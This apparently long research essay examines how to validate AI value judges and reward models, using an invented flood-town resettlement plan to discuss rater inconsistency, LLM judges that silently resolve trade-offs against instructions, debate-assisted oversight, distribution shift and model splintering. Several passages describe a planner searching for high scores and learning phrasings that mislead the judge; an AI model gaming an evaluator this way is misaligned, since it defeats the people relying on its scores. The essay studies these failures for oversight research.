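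The other dataset rates how harmful requests are. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time, although this figure comes from only three pairs of requests. Collecting more ratings would average out the inconsistency if it were just random noise, but the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent raters leads to better reward models.

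Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and type of content. Constructed preferences are probably the greater danger for the resettlement plan. The plan gives people plenty to think about, and most of the inconsistent ratings of value-laden content in the first dataset came from constructed preferences.

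An invented example shows why agreement with such answers doesn't validate a judge. Seven panellists, who answer independently, have no settled view on resettlement. When asked whether residents should "leave their homes", each rejects the plan with probability 80%. When asked whether residents should "move to safe ground", each accepts it with probability 80%. A judge that rejects the plan will agree with the panel's majority 97% of the time under the first wording, but only 3% of the time under the second. A larger panel would make both majorities more likely. The validation has measured how well the judge predicts people's reaction to a phrase, and a planner that searches for high scores can learn to use the other phrase.

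Asking the panellists for their reasons may not expose the problem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They objected in only 9% of them, and some praised details of the answer they had turned down. They may still have had a preference, since some of their explanations fitted the original choice and people may not expect a website to deceive them.

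Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the human choices reversed. Reversing a random 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Reversing 30% did far more damage when Wu picked the closest comparisons, where people's preferences are probably weakest. Reversing a random half left no information in the choices. Using the reward model trained on them to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, yet the score it gave the chosen answer kept rising as the number of answers grew.

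### Judges that fill in a missing trade-off

A panel without a settled view can hesitate, but a language-model judge may settle the conflict without any indication in its output that it has done so. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this silent value completion and define it as giving a definite verdict without declaring the extra premise it requires.

They give a test for whether a rubric supports a verdict. Let $x$ list how much better or worse the plan is than staying put on each criterion, and let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports acceptance only if

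$$\min_{w \in W} \; w \cdot x > 0,$$

and it supports rejection only if the maximum is below zero. Otherwise the rubric doesn't determine a verdict.

Suppose the resettlement scores +0.6 on safety and −0.4 on attachment to the river. If safety has weight $w$ and attachment has weight $1-w$, the total is $0.6w - 0.4(1-w) = w - 0.4$. A rubric that allows any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 for safety gives totals from −0.1 to +0.3, so the plan could pass or fail under it. If the town declares that safety must count for at least half, the total is always positive and the plan passes. The added premise is then on record, so residents can object to it.

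Pan and colleagues tested how judges handle such cases by telling six open-weight models exactly which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The instructions told the models to choose an answer only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer was better on some criterion, the models had to report that the case was undetermined. The instructions also forbade choosing the answer that was better on most criteria. All six models handled every clear-cut case correctly, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer after the two swapped places, and all of these picks followed the forbidden majority rule.

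These models ran without step-by-step reasoning. In a separate test with reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 conflicts. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves under a rubric that didn't say how to resolve conflicts, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of a conflict, and in 119 of those it stated no premise for its choice. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. The tasks were simple, such as arithmetic, with criteria like completeness and concision, so these rates may not hold for moral conflicts.

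A declared trade-off can also misrepresent the people it is for. Pan and colleagues used human ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness to predict each rater's overall choice. A strict rule contradicted that choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used the rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of three other raters' scores. A flood judge could therefore weigh safety against attachment exactly as the town decided and still be wrong about many residents' preferences, because residents disagree about how much of each the plan provides.

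### Approval that nobody observes

Suppose now that the panel has plenty of time, honest drawings and a firm opinion. Its verdict $y$ could still differ from the verdict $y^*$ that its members would give after idealized reflection. If they differ on a fraction $\delta$ of plans, then

$$\big|\Pr[J \ne y] - \delta\big| \;\le\; \Pr[J \ne y^*] \;\le\; \Pr[J \ne y] + \delta.$$

The flood judge disagrees with the panel on 2% of plans. If $\delta$ is 1%, the judge is wrong about idealized approval on 1% to 3% of plans. If $\delta$ is 20%, it is wrong on 18% to 22%. More panel verdicts make the 2% estimate more precise but give no information about $\delta$.

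$\delta$ is plausibly small for levees, but there is much less reason to think so for resettlement. The residents' opinion ten years after the move doesn't settle the matter, because living on the hill may have changed what they care about.

The town could get indirect evidence by letting the panel deliberate longer. If many verdicts change between the first hour and the first day, the one-hour verdicts are a poor guide to what the panel would conclude on reflection. If almost none change between the first day and the first week, a few more weeks probably wouldn't matter much. But this only tests reflection that people can do. If idealized reflection requires knowledge that nobody has, the verdicts could be stable for years and still be wrong about $y^*$.

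### Which remedy helps with which failure

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More time and expert panels | Missing time or information | Experts on landslides don't know how much the residents value the river |
| AI critique or debate | Missing information, misleading presentation | The assistant can mislead people too |
| Splitting the plan into parts | Plans too long or technical to assess whole | Some parts still need a hard judgement |
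| Waiting for outcomes | Unforeseen consequences | Results come late, and only for plans the town carries out |
| A "no verdict" label | Answers from people with no settled view | The plan stays outside the region |

None of these makes idealized approval observable, though more time and better information should bring the panel's verdict closer to it.

Giving evaluators extra time, the most obvious remedy, can also entrench a mistake. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched a language model's answers online before judging them, and afterwards were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

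In another study, Recchia and colleagues tested help from the model itself by giving 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning a 2023 model. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. In the 192 cases where the model was wrong, people reached the right answer 72 times. Showing them arguments for both answers beforehand helped in these cases but had no significant benefit overall.

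Debate has since done better with a much stronger model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true and a false statement, and people judged which was true. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

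The improvement is real, but labels this inaccurate are of limited use for validation. If the labels are right 57.6% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the judge's, a perfect judge will agree with 57.6% of them, and a judge that is wrong about one plan in ten will agree with 56.1%. Even with 1,000 labels, the sampling error is about plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the town couldn't tell these two judges apart. A more neutral panel might do better, because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

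Replacing the human panel with a language model doesn't reliably help. After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

An AI critic can instead point out problems and leave the verdict to people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but 92.3% of that reviewer's criticisms were correct, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. A flood panel with such a critic would probably notice the landslide risk in the appendix, but it would also have to recognize the false alarms. AI help can also turn good verdicts into bad ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes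 two items on which all three unaided raters were right and all three raters with AI help were wrong. These items were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

Splitting the resettlement plan would let engineers assess the slope and accountants assess the cost. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some parts of a hard research task may still require judgements on which experts disagree. Splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, which the paper treats as an open question for research on AI alignment. In the resettlement plan, it would be as hard as before to judge whether safety from floods is worth leaving the river. Small errors also add up. If a plan is sound only when all ten of its parts are, and the panel judges each part correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, it judges all ten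 correctly only about 60% of the time.

The town could wait to see whether the shops followed the residents, but it would need the answer ten years earlier. It would also learn only about the plans it carried out, so it would never discover that it had rejected a good one.

A "no verdict" label means evaluators don't have to force an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of survey answers can change dramatically when people are allowed to say "I don't know". The label should be separate from "both verdicts are reasonable", which is a settled view. It can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, since a panel could use it to avoid difficult plans and the judge could copy the panel. The town should therefore report how many plans received no verdict alongside the judge's error rate on the rest.

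### Does the region end where unaided competence ends?

On one view, a verdict cannot be validated when evaluators cannot assess the outcome, because a human verdict is a useful check only if the human could have noticed that the judge was wrong. If a town's panel understands a resettlement plan only through an AI assistant's explanation, its verdict is only as reliable as the assistant, and the town has to validate the assistant instead. Recchia and colleagues' findings give this view some support. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system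 grew stronger.

The opposing view is that checking a claim can be easier than discovering it. A panellist who would never have found the landslide risk can still read the relevant page of the survey once a critic points to it. The verdict then rests on the survey as well as the assistant. Carro and colleagues' result is evidence that this can work, since people corrected some false beliefs on subjects they knew little about.

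People might also extend their verdicts from easier cases. Suppose the residents have firm views about moving one street, a school or a neighbourhood after a landslide. If those verdicts determined the verdict on moving the whole town, the resettlement plan would be in the agreement set without anyone having to judge it directly. But the two models described earlier, of the residents' present wishes and of their wishes after the move, could both fit these verdicts too.

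Carro and colleagues tested whether corrections extend a short way beyond the debated question by asking people a related question after the debate. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence that corrections carry over.

For factual questions, researchers could decide between the two views by experimenting with plans that experts can assess but the panel can't. Assisted evaluation would extend the region if the assisted panel was more accurate than either the panel or the assistant alone, especially on plans where the assistant was wrong. This advantage would also have to last after a planner had trained against the assisted verdicts. The stricter view would gain support if the panel did no better than it would by copying the assistant, or if its verdicts followed whichever side wrote more persuasively.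 Researchers could test extension from easier cases in a similar way, by hiding the experts' verdicts on hard plans and trying to predict them from verdicts on easy ones.

When the question is about attitudes, no expert has a correct answer to check the verdict against. The best available evidence would be whether residents who heard different arguments from different assistants reached the same verdict, and still held it months later when the question was reworded. If they did, that would suggest they had formed a real view, unless the assistants all favored the same verdict. If the verdicts depended on the assistant, the town would have a good reason to record "no verdict".

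Current evidence favours assisted evaluation only for factual questions, and even there the gains are too small to support an error rate anywhere near 2%. The town could reasonably use critics and engineers to extend its validation to whether the hillside is stable, but it has no comparable evidence for extending that validation to whether the residents should give up the river.

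## Does "validated" mean anything when the possible plans are open-ended?

Even a panel that can assess every plan it reads will read only some of them, and nobody can list all the plans a capable planner might write. A sceptic could say that "validated" therefore describes only the flood town's 1,000 checked plans. The sceptic can point to the length of plans, the choice of words to describe them, and new plans that separate things that had always occurred together.

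### Coverage collapses as plans get longer

Suppose a plan consists of 200 steps, and at each step the new planner is at most 1.05 times as likely as the reference planner to make any given choice. The ratios multiply, so the density ratio for a whole plan can reach

$$1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000.$$

With an error rate of 2%, the density-ratio bound is useless above 50, which this planner could pass after about 80 steps.

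Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that reweighting old data by these ratios gives the right answer on average, but the variance of the weights may grow exponentially with the horizon. Estimating this growth from samples can hide it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an attempt to measure it from 100,000 simulated episodes. The estimate was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true value cannot be, because most of the true value came from sequences so rare that the simulation never drew them. A town that estimated its density ratios from a sample of plans could underestimate the problem for the same reason.

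Landesberg and Narayan show that coverage falls sharply as texts get longer, even if the developer knows every probability exactly. They simulated texts of different lengths and measured what share of the old planner's texts looked typical of the new planner. For medium and large shifts, this share fell from over 80% at 25 tokens (words or parts of words) to under 1% at 400.

The figure of 17,000 still overstates the effect of such a small shift. Suppose each step is a choice between two options. The reference planner chooses at random, and the new planner picks one of them 52.5% of the time. Only the plan with the favored option at all 200 steps has a ratio of 17,000, and in practice neither planner will ever write it. The chi-squared bound, which averages the squared ratio, limits the error rate to 18%. But this bound also grows exponentially with length, and it passes 100% well before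 2,000 steps. If the new planner picks the favored option 60% of the time, the bound passes 100% after about 100 steps.

### Nearness depends on the description

The town could instead ask whether a new plan is similar to the checked ones. In an invented example, the panel has accepted a plan that costs 30 million euros and moves nobody, and rejected one that costs 40 million and moves 20 households. A new plan costs 30 million and moves 20 households. If the town counts cost in millions and adds the difference in cost to the difference in households moved, the new plan is 20 units from the accepted plan and 10 from the rejected one. If it counts cost in hundreds of thousands, these distances become 20 and 100, so changing only the unit makes the accepted plan the nearest one.

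The words we use to describe observations also affect which predictions those observations seem to support, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1955. He defined "grue" objects as green ones that someone examines before a certain date and blue ones that nobody examines before then. Every emerald that people examine before that date is both green and grue. The same observations therefore seem to support two predictions about the other emeralds, that they are green and that they are blue.

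The town could similarly call a plan "stayish" if the panel has read it and it leaves the residents where they are, or if the panel hasn't read it and it moves them uphill. All 1,000 checked plans are stayish, and so is the resettlement plan, but an ordinary levee plan that the panel hasn't read is not.

Goodman argued that whether a definition has to mention what has already been examined depends on which words you start with. "Stayish" looks like a trick because its definition mentions what the panel has read, but somebody who grew up with "stayish" and a matching word for its opposite would have to mention the panel's reading to define "leaves the residents where they are". Counting shared properties doesn't help either, unless the town first decides which properties count. If every possible set of plans counts as a property, any two of 1,001 plans share $2^{999}$ properties, because each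 of the other 999 plans can be in the set or out of it.

Goodman suggested preferring the words that people have already used to make successful predictions, which he called "entrenched". An embedding does something similar, since the language model that computes it learned from the way people write. Preferring entrenched words is sensible for levees, but it doesn't settle how to describe the resettlement, because "flood protection" and "eviction" are both well entrenched and lead to different comparisons.

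Testing a distance against the judge's errors on checked plans will rule out many bad descriptions, but it won't rule out one that differs from a good description only on plans the panel hasn't read.

### Features that come apart

In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2026) uses "model splintering" to mean a change in the features an agent uses to model the world. Such a change can make a previously clear goal ambiguous.

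One of his examples involves sorting objects called rubes and bleggs. In training, every rube is a smooth red cube that doesn't glow, and every blegg is a furry blue egg that does. A rule that counts red objects then gives the same number of rubes as a rule that counts cubes. So does any weighted mixture

$$\alpha\cdot\text{red} + \beta\cdot\text{smooth} + \gamma\cdot\text{cube} + \delta\cdot\text{dark}$$

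whose weights add up to 1. The weight on red can even be negative. Later, a furry red cube turns up. The rules now disagree, and the training data don't determine which one is right.

In every plan the flood panel has checked, keeping the residents safe also meant keeping their houses dry. The resettlement plan keeps the residents safe but abandons the houses. A judge that scores plans by the residents' safety and a judge that scores them by whether the houses stay dry could both match all 1,000 verdicts.

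The plan is therefore outside the agreement set, but that only helps if both rules were among the candidates. If the town wrote down only one feature, "protects the town", it may not notice that there are two rules.

A commenter on an earlier post by Armstrong objected that a system can leave its training distribution without any change in its features. For example, a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may fail on a white cat even though it already represents both color and shape. Armstrong replied that the remedies may be similar whether or not the features change, but the difference matters for validation. If the town knows that safety and dry houses always go together in its sample, it can commission a few plans that separate them and ask the panel to judge them, but it can't do this for a distinction nobody has thought of.

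### What if people care about only a few features?

The best reply to the first two difficulties is that most details of a plan don't matter. People may care about its cost, the safety of the residents, the farmland lost and the households moved, but not about the order of the chapters. The new planner can then write very different texts without leaving the validated region, as long as it produces familiar combinations of these features.

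To make this precise, let $\phi(x)$ be the list of relevant features of plan $x$. Suppose the judge's chance of error is the same for all plans with the same list $z$, and call it $e(z)$. Then

$$\text{err}_Q(J) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[w_\phi(\phi(x))\, e(\phi(x))\big], \qquad w_\phi(z) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[w(x) \mid \phi(x) = z\big].$$

The new weight $w_\phi(z)$ is the density ratio for the list of features. It is an average of the ratios for all plans with that list, so it can't exceed the largest of those ratios. If steps are independent and only four of the 200 affect the features, the ratio is at most $1.05^4$, or about 1.22. The flood judge's bound then rises only from 2% to 2.4%. The town also no longer has to decide how similar two texts are, because it compares only their features.

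Reinforcement learning has a well-known version of this reply. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) reweights single visits to a state and action instead of whole sequences, so the ratios no longer multiply over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the environment must be a Markov decision process, in which the next step depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore contain everything from the past that still matters.

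The reply also applies to Landesberg and Narayan's simulation. They made the outcome depend only on the first token and noise. Anyone who knew this could have reweighted the old texts by the first token alone, and the weights would have been the same at every length. Coverage collapsed because their method treated every token as if it might matter.

A value judge must ignore a plan's wording even if people already do, because otherwise a planner can keep the plan's features fixed and search for phrases that mislead the judge. The town could enforce this by giving the judge only the list of features, but then it would have to check the person or system that fills in the list.

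A more serious problem is that the list has to be complete. Suppose it records cost and the residents' safety but not whether the houses stay dry. A new planner writes only resettlement plans, with the same mix of costs and safety ratings as the old plans. The density ratio over the list is then 1 throughout, and the town calculates an error rate of 2%, even if the judge is wrong about every new plan.

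The town could look for missing features by checking whether the panel treats plans with the same listed features differently. This would reveal a missing feature that varies among the checked plans. But the houses stayed dry in all of those plans, so no analysis of the verdicts could show that people care about keeping houses dry. The reply therefore replaces a claim about coverage with a claim that the list is complete, and splintering is a reason to doubt that claim.

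### Complete features and good coverage pull apart

A town that cautiously lists every feature it can think of makes coverage harder. Statisticians have the same problem when they compare treated and untreated people. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adjusting for more characteristics usually makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing. But it also makes treatment easier to predict, so there may be nobody comparable in the other group. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that, in several cases, requiring a fixed degree of overlap as the number of characteristics grows forces the average difference between the two groups' means towards zero.

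In an invented example, the town can tolerate a density ratio of 3.2, as it did earlier with a 10% limit on the error rate. The features are independent, and each appears in half of the reference planner's plans. With four features, the new planner can raise the frequency of each one from 50% to about 67%. With 40 features, it can raise each to only about 51.5%. A long list of features can therefore be plausibly complete but cover only planners that barely differ from the reference planner.

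I think the sceptic has shown that no finite set of verdicts can validate a judge for every possible plan. We can still make narrower claims in at least three ways.

### Naming the planner and the search

The town can limit its claim to one planner and one amount of search, for example that the judge is validated for picking the best of four plans from this planner. It can then check the claim by auditing winning plans. This doesn't require a density ratio, a similarity measure or a list of features.

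In Landesberg and Narayan's simulation, the typical error from reweighting old texts grew 20- to 50-fold with length for medium and large shifts, but the error from scoring fresh texts from the new planner stayed at about 0.01 at every length. They also recommend separate audits, where relevant, for different time periods, groups of users or types of task. The town should therefore name the kind of request as well as the planner. A planner that the panel has checked on river towns may write quite different plans for a coastal city.

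Fresh samples also catch some splintering, although they can miss rare kinds of plan, as the town's first sample could miss the dam plans.

The town can claim that the levee plan comes from a source whose plans the judge misreads no more often than the upper limit estimated from the sample. It can say the same of the plan that combines a wetland, barriers and payments to farmers if the named planner produced it with the named search, even if no checked plan resembles that combination.

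If the planner wrote the resettlement plan, the same claim is formally true of that plan, but the town can infer little from an average error rate about a plan it knows to be unusual. Naming the planner also doesn't help with a consultant's proposal if he won't say how he found it.

### Validity as an argument for a use

In educational testing, Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. On this view, an algebra test may be valid for deciding who can skip a remedial course but not for deciding who would make a good engineer. Michael Kane turned this into a method in which the test's users write out the steps from the score to the decision, then look for evidence for each step, especially the most doubtful ones.

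For the flood judge, the argument might go as follows:

- The verdict responds to what the plan would do, and not to features such as a cost table. The town can test this by editing plans.
- The error rate on the checked plans also holds for the plans the town will receive. This needs a sample from the right planner and search.
- The panel's verdict is close to what people would approve of after careful reflection. Longer deliberation gives indirect evidence.
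- The judge's remaining errors are tolerable for the decision the town wants to make. This depends on which errors they are and how much harm they do.

Landesberg and Narayan state the third step as a "bridge assumption" that the trusted labels have the same average as the labels idealized deliberation would produce. They say that this assumption lies outside their statistical framework, and that choosing the labels requires expertise and an audit of construct validity. An argument in Kane's style states the assumption alongside the error rate, so readers can see that the error rate depends on it.

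A developer can use a declared domain, such as "plans under 40 million euros in which no household has to move", as a premise in such an argument. The domain helps justify using the judge only when the developer also explains the choice of limits and shows that the judge's errors within them are tolerable for a particular decision.

The town could probably support all four steps for the levee. The combination also requires that its measures don't interfere with one another. An engineer could check whether the wetland needs the same fields as the farmers. If it doesn't, and the town has reason to think that people judge the measures separately, it could rely on what it already knows about each one.

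The resettlement fails at the third step for the reasons discussed earlier, but the town could defend using the judge to decide whether the plan deserves a public meeting. A wrong "accept" would then waste an evening rather than ruin the town. The town would still need some evidence that the judge doesn't screen out good unusual plans, but less than it would need to start building.

This approach depends on someone noticing the assumptions. A premise that has held in every case so far is easy to leave out, which is the same problem as a missing feature. A developer can also write a persuasive argument for a poor judge, and no formula determines when the evidence is good enough. It should help to have the argument reviewed by critics who would gain from finding a gap, but they may not find one that nobody has imagined.

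### Validating how the judge handles novelty

The town could also test whether the judge recognizes unfamiliar plans and responds sensibly, instead of trying to validate its verdicts on them. Armstrong calls the broader ability to extend human values to situations that neither people nor the AI have seen before "value generalisation". In the first part of his theory, he argues that most ways AI alignment can fail are failures of this ability.

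He starts by observing that an aligned AI will face such situations, so it can't rely on copying past human judgments. He thinks values are harder to extend than facts. Scientists could drop the concept of a "vital force" when it stopped being useful, but an AI whose goal is to avoid human suffering can't drop "suffering" because the world has become strange. It has to work out what the concept should now cover, and it can't find the answer by experiment.

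Armstrong divides the task into three stages. The AI first has to notice that a situation is new in a way that matters for values, and stop. Then it has to work out which values and concepts are relevant, so it can ask people a useful question. Finally, it extends the values itself, with less and less help. He thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts once someone supplies the right ones, but bad at noticing when the description they were given is inadequate.

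His evidence from a current model is a single prompt, which he gave to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The prompt was based on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. In it, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says he isn't human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude replied that the fellow was human. Claude mentioned Diogenes and suggested that the listener should have used a bird, but didn't consider that he might be holding one.

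This is a nice illustration but very weak evidence. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, but says this was the point, since future systems will face misleading descriptions. He didn't report how people answered the same prompt, and many would probably also take "fellow" to mean a person. One commenter objected that someone who sees a chicken has vastly more information than a model given a few words about it, so the failure might come from the input rather than an inability to generalise. A value judge is in the same position, though, because it receives only the planner's description. If that description calls an eviction a "move to safe ground", the judge has to account for what has been left out.

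Another commenter argued that language models learn their values from human writing, so their values should extend about as far as people's do. A model would then become uncertain where people would also need to stop and think, unless later training damaged this tendency. That would help the town, but the commenter offered no measurements. The judges that Pan and colleagues tested are a reason for caution, because without step-by-step reasoning they often picked a winner when instructed to report a conflict.

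Commenters also asked what the research would involve and how anyone could verify that an AI's actions meet its moral goals. Armstrong replied that a good theory of generalisation would let people test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalises values at least as well as any human. He is keeping some details of the method private. He also expects the same ability to make AI systems generally more capable, and wants to develop it early, while they are still fairly weak. The town therefore does not yet have a public method it could apply to its judge.

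The town could still test the first stage by removing every plan of one kind, such as those with wetlands, from the examples used to build the judge, then checking whether the judge flags wetland plans as new. It would repeat this for other kinds of plan and also count how many ordinary plans the judge flags, because otherwise a judge that flags everything would pass.

If the judge passes this test, the town can claim that the judge had no reason to stop at the levee, and can rely on the ordinary error rate there. For the combination, the judge should flag that the wetland and the farmers may need the same fields. For the resettlement, it should flag that the plan keeps residents safe by moving them from their homes, and leave the verdict to people, which is the correct response if the residents have no settled view. The town could then claim that the judge tends to stop at plans like this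 one, but not that it can predict whether people would approve of them.

The weakness is that the sample size is the number of kinds of plan, however many plans there are of each kind. If the judge flags all of 20 kinds that the town held out, it could still miss up to 14% of kinds drawn in the same way, at 95% confidence. Future kinds won't be drawn in the same way, because the town can only hold out kinds that it already has. The sceptic's problem therefore also applies to the judge's ability to recognize novelty, although noticing that a plan is strange is easier than deciding whether people would approve of it. A planner that searches for high scores will also favor strange plans that the judge fails to flag, so the town would have to include that planner's highest-scoring plans in the test.
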